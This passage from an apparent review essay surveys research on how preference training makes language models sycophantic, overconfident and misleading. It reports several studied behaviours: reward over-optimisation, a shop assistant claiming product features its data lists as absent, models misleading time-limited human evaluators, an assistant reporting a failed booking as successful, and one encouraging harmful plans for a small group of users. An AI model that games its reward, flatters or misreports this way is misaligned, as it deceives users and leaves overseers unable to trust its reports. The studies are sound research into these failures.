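In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is e and β is 2, so the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the agreeing answers' advantage. The model keeps agreeing 30% of the time instead of rising to 54%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of two agreeing answers or of two correcting ones, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about clarity or tone within each group.

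The right penalty depends on the pressure, β, as well as on the ratings. In the case with the rare excellent correction, it would be 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2, and zero at β = 3, because sycophancy then falls without a penalty.

This correction doesn't remove sycophancy that the model already had. It also requires a detector that can recognise, during training, when a prompt contains a false claim and an answer endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, as when an answer leaves out everything that counts against the user's view, and the policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This holds only average sycophancy constant, so sycophancy could still rise on some prompts while falling on others.

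Other researchers have tried agreement penalties in practice, but Shapira and colleagues did not test the benefit of their minimal version. Nobody yet knows whether it preserves more of the value of RLHF than a cruder penalty would.

### When the reward model is wrong as well

The theorems assume an idealised form of RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. Real reward models learn from limited data, so the policy can exploit their mistakes even if the raters are unbiased.

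Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this problem. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

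Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants that depend on the proxy, they are

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimisation makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then checked that it still held at N = 60,000.

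Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

They suggested two main causes. First, some of the proxy's score is noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answers partly means choosing ones that scored too high by chance. This makes gains smaller than they look but shouldn't reverse them. Second, the proxy has to score answers unlike any in its training data, which probably causes the decline. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

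Gao and colleagues assumed in this experiment that the labels were right. They acknowledged that real labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when raters choose an answer that only appears to meet their aims. Shapira and colleagues study this problem, which collecting more comparisons can't fix.

Later researchers found over-optimisation beyond the original set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern recurs across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

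Larger reward models seem harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy trained against it scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition.

More data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

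√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. In the experiments, the best gold score followed the predicted √log M curve closely, even with random noise that changed a third of the labels. Like Gao's team, they didn't test labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

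### The preference stage in open models

The theory gives the direction of change for a known reward, but the size of the change in a real model has to be measured. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. Separate tests measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user disputed it, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

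Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised training, when each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, it made no difference or reduced sycophancy. Tülu 3, for example, gave up correct answers 50.9% of the time before the preference stage and 45.1% after it.

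These results are compatible with the theory, which allows preference training to raise or lower sycophancy and does not explain the starting rate. They are evidence against the idea that preference training creates most of a model's sycophancy. However, percentage points can make a change look small when the rate is already high. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 84.8% of the time before the preference stage and 92.0% after it, a rise of only 7.2 points that doubles the odds of agreeing.

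OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests during its preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also found an increase at this stage, and attributes it to a sycophantic teacher model whose sycophancy passed to OLMo 3 through the preference data. The increase is therefore poor evidence about human raters. Training the supervised model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, while six methods that also used the rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as the original training. In this model, then, most of the increase came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

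## Claims that please without being true: experiments before and after training

Most tests of sycophancy compare a model's answer with the facts, so they can't show whether a model that answered wrongly lacked the correct information or had it and gave a different answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases by putting the facts in the model's prompt, hiding them from the user, and recording the model's answers to the user before and after preference training.

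### A shop assistant with the product data

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in a simulated online shop. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true. A customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wants the cheapest product, out of three, that has it. The customer sees only the prices. The assistant, a small open model (Llama-2-7b or Llama-3-8b), also sees a list of eight features for each product, some marked as not specified.

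The researchers focused on the cheapest product because the customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. They wrote three versions of 1,200 scenarios, in which the assistant's data listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it unspecified. Another language model then recorded what each reply claimed about the feature. For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies claiming that the feature was present changed as follows.

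| Feature in the assistant's data | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones.

The three versions were equally common, so the table also shows how far a customer could rely on a "yes". Before training, 73% of the claims that a product had the feature concerned products whose data listed it. After training, only 39% did, compared with 33% for an assistant that ignored its data completely. The trained assistant still claimed absent features less often than present ones, so its answers still depended partly on the data. When the data didn't specify whether a product had the feature, Llama-3-8b conveyed this uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training but only 9.7% afterwards.

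### Measuring belief: the Bullshit Index

A model might have misread its data, in which case a false claim would be an honest mistake. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the assistant directly whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no. They took the probability that the model gave to "1" as its belief, p. They then compared these beliefs with the model's claims to customers, where y is 1 for a claim that the feature is present and 0 for a claim that it is absent:

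Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind the "present" and "absent" claims, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "present". The quantity r is an ordinary correlation in which one variable takes only two values.

In a simple example, an assistant discusses ten products and assigns a 90% probability that each of the first five has a certain feature and a 10% probability for each of the other five, so σ is 0.4. If it claims the feature for the first five only, r is (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the doubtful products, μ₁, its average belief for the products it claims have the feature, falls to 0.54, and q, the share of products with that claim, rises to 0.9. Then r is about 0.33 and the index is 0.67, although the assistant's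 beliefs haven't changed. An index near 1 means that claims are almost unrelated to beliefs. A model that always stated the opposite of its belief would also score 0, so a low index is evidence of honesty only if r is positive.

After preference training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained models made many more positive claims, especially where their measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than they had become confused about it. This problem is separate from a loss of calibration.

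The belief measure is crude because the question allowed only yes or no, so the model had to guess when a feature was unspecified. The researchers also acknowledge that the probability of a single token may not capture all of a model's uncertainty, and that the index works best in simple scenarios. However, the evidence on absent features hardly depends on the index, since the assistant had the correct information in its prompt, used it fairly often before training, and contradicted it in two-thirds of replies afterwards.

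### What one simulated shop can show

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had earlier generated the preferences that trained these models by having a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer instead of a person. It compared conversations with two shops and chose the more satisfactory service, which yielded 10,000 comparisons for training. It was given the prices, the customer's requirement and the conversations, but not the product data, so an assistant that invented a feature could win as easily as one that found a real one in that data.

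To check the model standing in for customers, the researchers showed ten of the scenarios to people, 30 for each, and the model's choice matched the majority every time. This is encouraging, but the model would still match all ten about a third of the time if its true rate of agreement were 90%. Simulated customers can also differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were unusually polite, and that instructing them to use fewer polite phrases moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different band of difficulty.

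The earlier paper also has the strongest evidence about the cause. The researchers trained a second assistant in the same way, except that the simulated customer learned whether its purchase met the requirement before choosing between the shops. 200 real people then each used one of the two assistants. Right after the conversation, they rated the two about equally, with 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.69 for the other. Once they had learned what they had bought, the ratings were 2.65 for the ordinary version and 3.71 for the other. Regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the ordinary version and 23% for the other. The training of the two assistants differed in what the simulated customer knew when it gave its preference, which makes it hard to blame the false claims on the optimiser or on training in general.

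The effect was much smaller outside the shop. Liang and colleagues used another model to look for four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. In the shop, these rose by 27 to 58 percentage points. They rose by 8 to 10 points across 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, and by 4 to 10 points on political questions. Even these smaller figures are uncertain, because people asked to spot the same kinds of language hardly agreed with one another. On one standard test of recognising made-up answers, accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, but random guessing would score 50%, so the model was only slightly better than chance to begin with. The average score on another test barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43.

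The experiment shows that preference training can make a model say things that conflict with information it has and can report. It can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot, because the models were small and trained on a single kind of conversation, in which a false "yes" was rewarded and the judge couldn't catch it. A developer who mixes in other data, or whose raters can look up the television, should expect a smaller effect, though nobody has used this design to measure how much smaller.

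### Human evaluators with a time limit

Wen and colleagues tested the finished models with human participants, using two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests.

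In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each evaluator judged a sample of answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

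The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, a rule that tracked their evaluators' judgements fairly well.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Answers misjudged, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
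|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable rewards, reproduces figures that show it falling by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena run. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of its mistakes doesn't explain the rise. A few gullible evaluators don't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of all evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors on the trained model's answers. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since the readers used their full three minutes on both models and the programmers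 spent slightly longer on the trained one.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than in the main runs. They concluded that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The critique, and the bugs it found

Three researchers who had wanted to build on this work began by rerunning its code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reproduced the original pattern for the Chatbot Arena reward, with reward rising and accuracy slipping. But their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The supervised model that Wen's team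 had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. Looking for the reason, they found several problems in the set-up:

- The reward models for the reading task never saw the story. They received the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.
- The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text still settled the question, it judged that 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information.
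- In the programming task, the code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which removed part of roughly a third of them. The same limit applied to the model's own programs. A model under that limit has a reason to write denser code, which is harder for people to check.

The original team replied that they had deliberately kept the full story from the reward model. They argued that real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that human judges in earlier research on the same stories hadn't seen the full text either. They added that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other information to help them, and that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also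 omits the story from the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

The reply gives a fair reason for a judge to know less than the model it is judging, but not for hiding most of the story from the model too. A developer might well accept rushed raters, but would be unlikely to choose to train a model on questions it can't answer.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the Chatbot Arena run. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. The reward still came from the same kind of human votes, but accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it fell from about 52% to 50%. In their appendix, they give the rise as 36% to 70% and don't explain why the starting points differ.

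They attribute the original failure "entirely" to the missing text, but their own follow-up doesn't support that. When they kept the new model and removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it did not fall as reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step had therefore already removed the decline, and they didn't test those two changes separately. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell as reward rose, a stricter standard than the original finding, in which approval rose and correctness did not.

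### What survives

The critique didn't repeat the human measurements, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained models still stands. But the bugs change what that finding is evidence of. A reward model without access to the story can only reward how an argument sounds, and a model trained without the story can offer little else. The reading results therefore describe training in which both models mostly lacked the information needed to tell what was true, and they probably overstate what happens in a properly built pipeline. This includes the results for the reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that version, but its reward model also lacked access to the story.

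The programming result is better supported. The model saw most of the problems in full, and the reward depended on running the code, so a correct program always earned it, although some incorrect ones did too. The output limit could still plausibly explain part of the effect, and nobody has rerun the training without it.

The corrected reading run shows that accuracy can rise under a reward learned from human votes, but no people judged the model's answers. At 72% accuracy, the model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The run did not test whether people would accept those wrong answers more readily than before training, which is what Wen and colleagues had measured. A model could become both more accurate and more convincing when wrong. The critique also rests on very few runs, since each took about three days on eight high-end processors.

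The reading experiment provides little evidence about what the model believed, with or without the bugs. Wen and colleagues measured whether answers were correct and whether people approved of them, not what the model took to be true. A model that had seen a tenth of the story often had no true belief to contradict. The shop experiment is better evidence about belief because its assistant had the relevant facts, though the preferences used to train it came from a machine. No experiment of this kind has yet combined a well-informed model, human preferences and a measure of belief.

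Both sides accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory. They say it has also happened in deployed products, but through training on users' feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users tended to give the assistant a bad rating when it mentioned the error, and it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-style setting, only some users rewarded encouragement of harmful plans. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from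 their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The booking result resembles the shop experiment because the assistant had received the error message but reported the opposite. Both experiments also relied on machines to play people. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, but argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of users rated this way. No independent group appears to have repeated their experiment with simulated or real users.

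## Lost calibration: confidence rises while accuracy does not

A wrong answer does less harm if the user can see that the model's confidence in it is low. In a calibrated model, low confidence means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training tends to make them overconfident. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) includes a well-known chart of this change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the chart as evidence that calibration can get worse even when accuracy improves.

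### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of 10 percentage points each, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48% of them right, a gap of 0.42. It answers another 500 with 60% confidence and gets 57% right, a gap of 0.03. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.21 + 0.015, or 0.225.

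A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have a perfect ECE of zero. Some researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness.

A model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to its answer, which a researcher reads from the model's output, or the level of certainty it gives in words or numbers when asked.

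### Gemma and Qwen before and after

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025; later published in the Findings of ACL 2026) compared the base and released versions of seven open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. The results below are from MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions across 14 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, base → released | ECE, base → released |
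|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, rising in three models and falling in four, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose at least fivefold in all of them. ECE rose because the models became much more confident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%, but the largest model's accuracy rose only from 35.0% to 36.2%.

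Post-training did improve other abilities. The 27B model's score on hard competition maths rose from 24.9% to 63.1%, and its score on a test of following explicit instructions rose from 20.3% to 80.6%. The model gained little or nothing on questions that mainly test knowledge, but it became far more confident on those questions too.

### Averaging the two versions

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to mix the base model with the released one. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the two versions have the same layout, so they can be blended number by number:

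merged weights = (1 − λ) · base weights + λ · released weights

The main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two versions instead of a straight line, but plain averaging gave almost the same scores. Neither method needs further training. The results for Gemma 3 27B were as follows.

| | Base | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 49.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
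| MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Following instructions | 20.3% | 51.9% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Hard maths | 24.9% | 52.6% | 63.1% | 63.1% |

An even mix was 4.1 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the released model and recovered more than half of the lost calibration. For the 12B model, the accuracy gain was 4.3 points. The gains over the base models were smaller, at 2.5 and 1.7 points. The even mix also lost much of the 27B model's ability to follow instructions. With λ = 0.9, the model kept nearly all of that ability but recovered only about a third of the lost calibration.

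Safety fell more. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, the released 12B model scored 86.4 and its base model scored 43.2. The mix with λ = 0.9 scored 58.2, so moving a tenth of the way back to the base model lost about two-thirds of the safety gain. The even mix scored 43.3, almost the same as the base. Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than its base, but most of their Qwen mixes scored a little below the Qwen base model on this test. Merging may suit a developer who wants well-calibrated answers to exam questions, but a merged model would need safety training again before it could be used as a public chatbot.

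### Which training stage is responsible

The released models had been through every stage of post-training, so this comparison can't show that human ratings caused the loss. Tülu 3's developers published the model after each stage, which lets researchers compare the stages separately. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each version 22,267 trivia questions and counted the wrong answers to which it gave a probability of at least 95%, averaged over the pieces of the answer. These made up 0.28% of all answers for the base model, 1.16% after supervised training, 2.79% after preference training and 3.83% after training on automatically checked rewards.

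Confident right answers also became more common, so some of the added confidence was justified. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for what should be the same base model, and they differ on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

Other experiments also found that confidence can rise without human ratings. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on maths problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence on a maths competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even as its reasoning improved. Supervised training doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three methods on identical data, which included exercises in judging the model's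 own answers. Supervised training reduced the ECE to 0.034, but reinforcement learning and DPO didn't fix the miscalibration.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models start out calibrated. Text prediction penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of two-option questions but right only 60% of the time. Cutting its confidence to 60% would lower its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Long training should remove errors that are this easy to correct, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. In line with this, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, while post-trained models weren't. Base models also lost calibration when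 they reasoned step by step, since a model can't easily predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

Rewards create a different incentive, which can make a model overconfident even when every answer is scored correctly. Suppose a model faces two-option questions that it can't tell apart, where the likelier option is right 60% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The likelier option earns 0.6 on average and the other earns 0.4. A calibrated model that samples its answers picks the likelier option 60% of the time and is right 52% of the time. Picking that option every time would raise its accuracy to 60%, but its confidence would rise to 100%. With a KL penalty, the formula for the trained policy gives the likelier option a probability of 77% at β = 4 and 92% at β = 10.

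Training on human preferences can have the same effect, even if raters don't favour confident wording, because it also shifts probability towards whichever answer tends to win. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to "preference collapse", in which the trained model neglects alternatives to the favoured answer.

### The penalty for hedging

Wording does affect the rewards that reward models give, though, and this part of the problem is easier to trace to human comparisons. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached a high or a low confidence score to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as the worse of a pair.

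The researchers then tested whether this preference affects the trained model. They trained Llama 3 8B with reinforcement learning in three ways and asked each resulting model to state its confidence on six tests. Two of the runs included training prompts that asked for a confidence score, and these two differed only in the reward model. One used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version retrained to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The averages below are for answers given without written reasoning.

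| Training | Average ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.43 |
| Ordinary RLHF, no requests for confidence | 0.41 |
| Requests for confidence, ordinary reward model | 0.46 |
| Requests for confidence, corrected reward model | 0.37 |

Training with the corrected reward model gave a lower ECE than training with the ordinary one on all six tests, with similar accuracy. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the ordinary reward model also cut the AUC from 0.61 to 0.50, so stated confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. With the corrected reward model, the AUC stayed at 0.61. This is good evidence that a reward model's preferences can make stated confidence less reliable.

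Leng and colleagues also conclude that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but these results don't support that. When training didn't include requests for confidence, ECE fell on four of the six tests. Calibration worsened mainly when the reward model could directly score a statement of confidence.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When only the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced this bias by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity, with no loss of accuracy on a general test. They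 didn't train any chatbots on the reward models, so the effect on finished assistants is unknown.

The bias is more against doubt than in favour of emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human annotators also marked down hedged statements but did not prefer emphatic ones. A model trained on such comparisons would learn to leave out expressions of uncertainty, so its guesses would read like facts. Instructions to raters can have the opposite effect, as InstructGPT's hedging suggests.

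### Probabilities and words

Post-training usually worsens the calibration of both the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and the confidence it states. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on four-option questions. Post-training made all six more accurate, but average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22 for answer probabilities and from 0.39 to 0.61 for confidence stated as a percentage. Most of the increase for answer probabilities remained when the researchers removed the chat format.

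The figures for stated confidence look worse partly because of the method. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked how confident it was. Three of the four were wrong, so a model that always claimed certainty would score 0.75. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B scored 0.71. Models were also, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, depending on the confidence measure. Attributing the model's answer to the user before asking for a confidence rating therefore improved calibration without retraining.

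Stated confidence and probabilities aren't always equally miscalibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a November study of seven models, found them about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the expected calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for probabilities. Earlier studies disagree about which measure is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers compare them, even for identical answers. The before-and-after evidence comes from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it can't show how much calibration the commercial models lose.

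### The polite liar

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) interprets these failures philosophically, arguing that RLHF rewards the appearance of knowledge because raters like fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. In one of its examples, a chatbot gave the time in Tokyo to the minute and admitted only when challenged that it had no access to a clock. Following Frankfurt's account of bullshit, DeVilling describes this as "structural indifference" to truth rather than deception, because it comes from the reward and requires no intention to mislead.

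The evidence on hedging supports his account of the incentive, but he goes too far in describing a reward in which "truth carries no gradient". In Sharma and colleagues' regression, raters preferred truthful answers when all else was equal. In the maths experiment, a reward based entirely on correct answers also produced overconfidence, so indifference to truth can't be the whole cause.

DeVilling also describes the resulting models as "statistically calibrated, rhetorically overconfident". On this view, a model might be 60% sure who built the first practical steam engine, and answer about 60% of such questions correctly, yet state the name without qualification. But Hu and colleagues found that the released Gemma models' probabilities were badly overconfident too, so the problem isn't limited to phrasing.

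A weaker version of DeVilling's claim may still hold. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers estimated a model's accuracy from its internal activity and adjusted its stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Some models therefore retain information about their likely errors that their stated confidence doesn't convey. DeVilling is also right that calibrated probabilities don't help someone who sees only the text. Even if weight averaging fully restored those probabilities, the user would still read an unqualified guess unless the developer also trained the model to express uncertainty.

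## Whether a warm manner costs accuracy

Many people use chatbots for company and emotional support, so developers increasingly train them to sound kind. People sometimes sacrifice candour for kindness, as when they soften bad news or tell a friend a white lie. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound warm also makes it less accurate. *Nature* published their study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April.

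### Five models retrained on kinder answers

The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 3,667 replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The researchers then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to reproduce the rewritten replies.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, so it can show whether training a model to imitate a friendly style makes it less accurate, but not whether human ratings do.

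The original and warm versions of each model gave free-text answers to questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy claims and medicine, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy claims and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for model and test, was 7.43 points. The University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, includes an example about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. An original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin, while the warm version said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

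The researchers also added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

### The averages and the headline figure

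The abstract of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", but this range describes the worse-affected cases, not the typical one. The main average is below the range, and the other two are near the bottom of it. The preprint's tables list the increase for each model and each kind of message, averaged over the four tests. These increases run from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and only a little over a third of them exceed 10. Most of those belong to Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b, the only two models whose overall average is above 10, while GPT-4o's average is about 5.

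| Increase in errors after warm training, in points | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The average effect of sadness does not hold for every model. On questions without a false belief, sadness more than doubled the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

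Only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs reflects added sycophancy. The figure is an average over every kind of message, including emotional ones, and in the same analysis warm models made 7.6 points more errors than the originals even when the user stated no belief. The false belief itself widened the gap by only about 3.4 points.

### What the controls rule out

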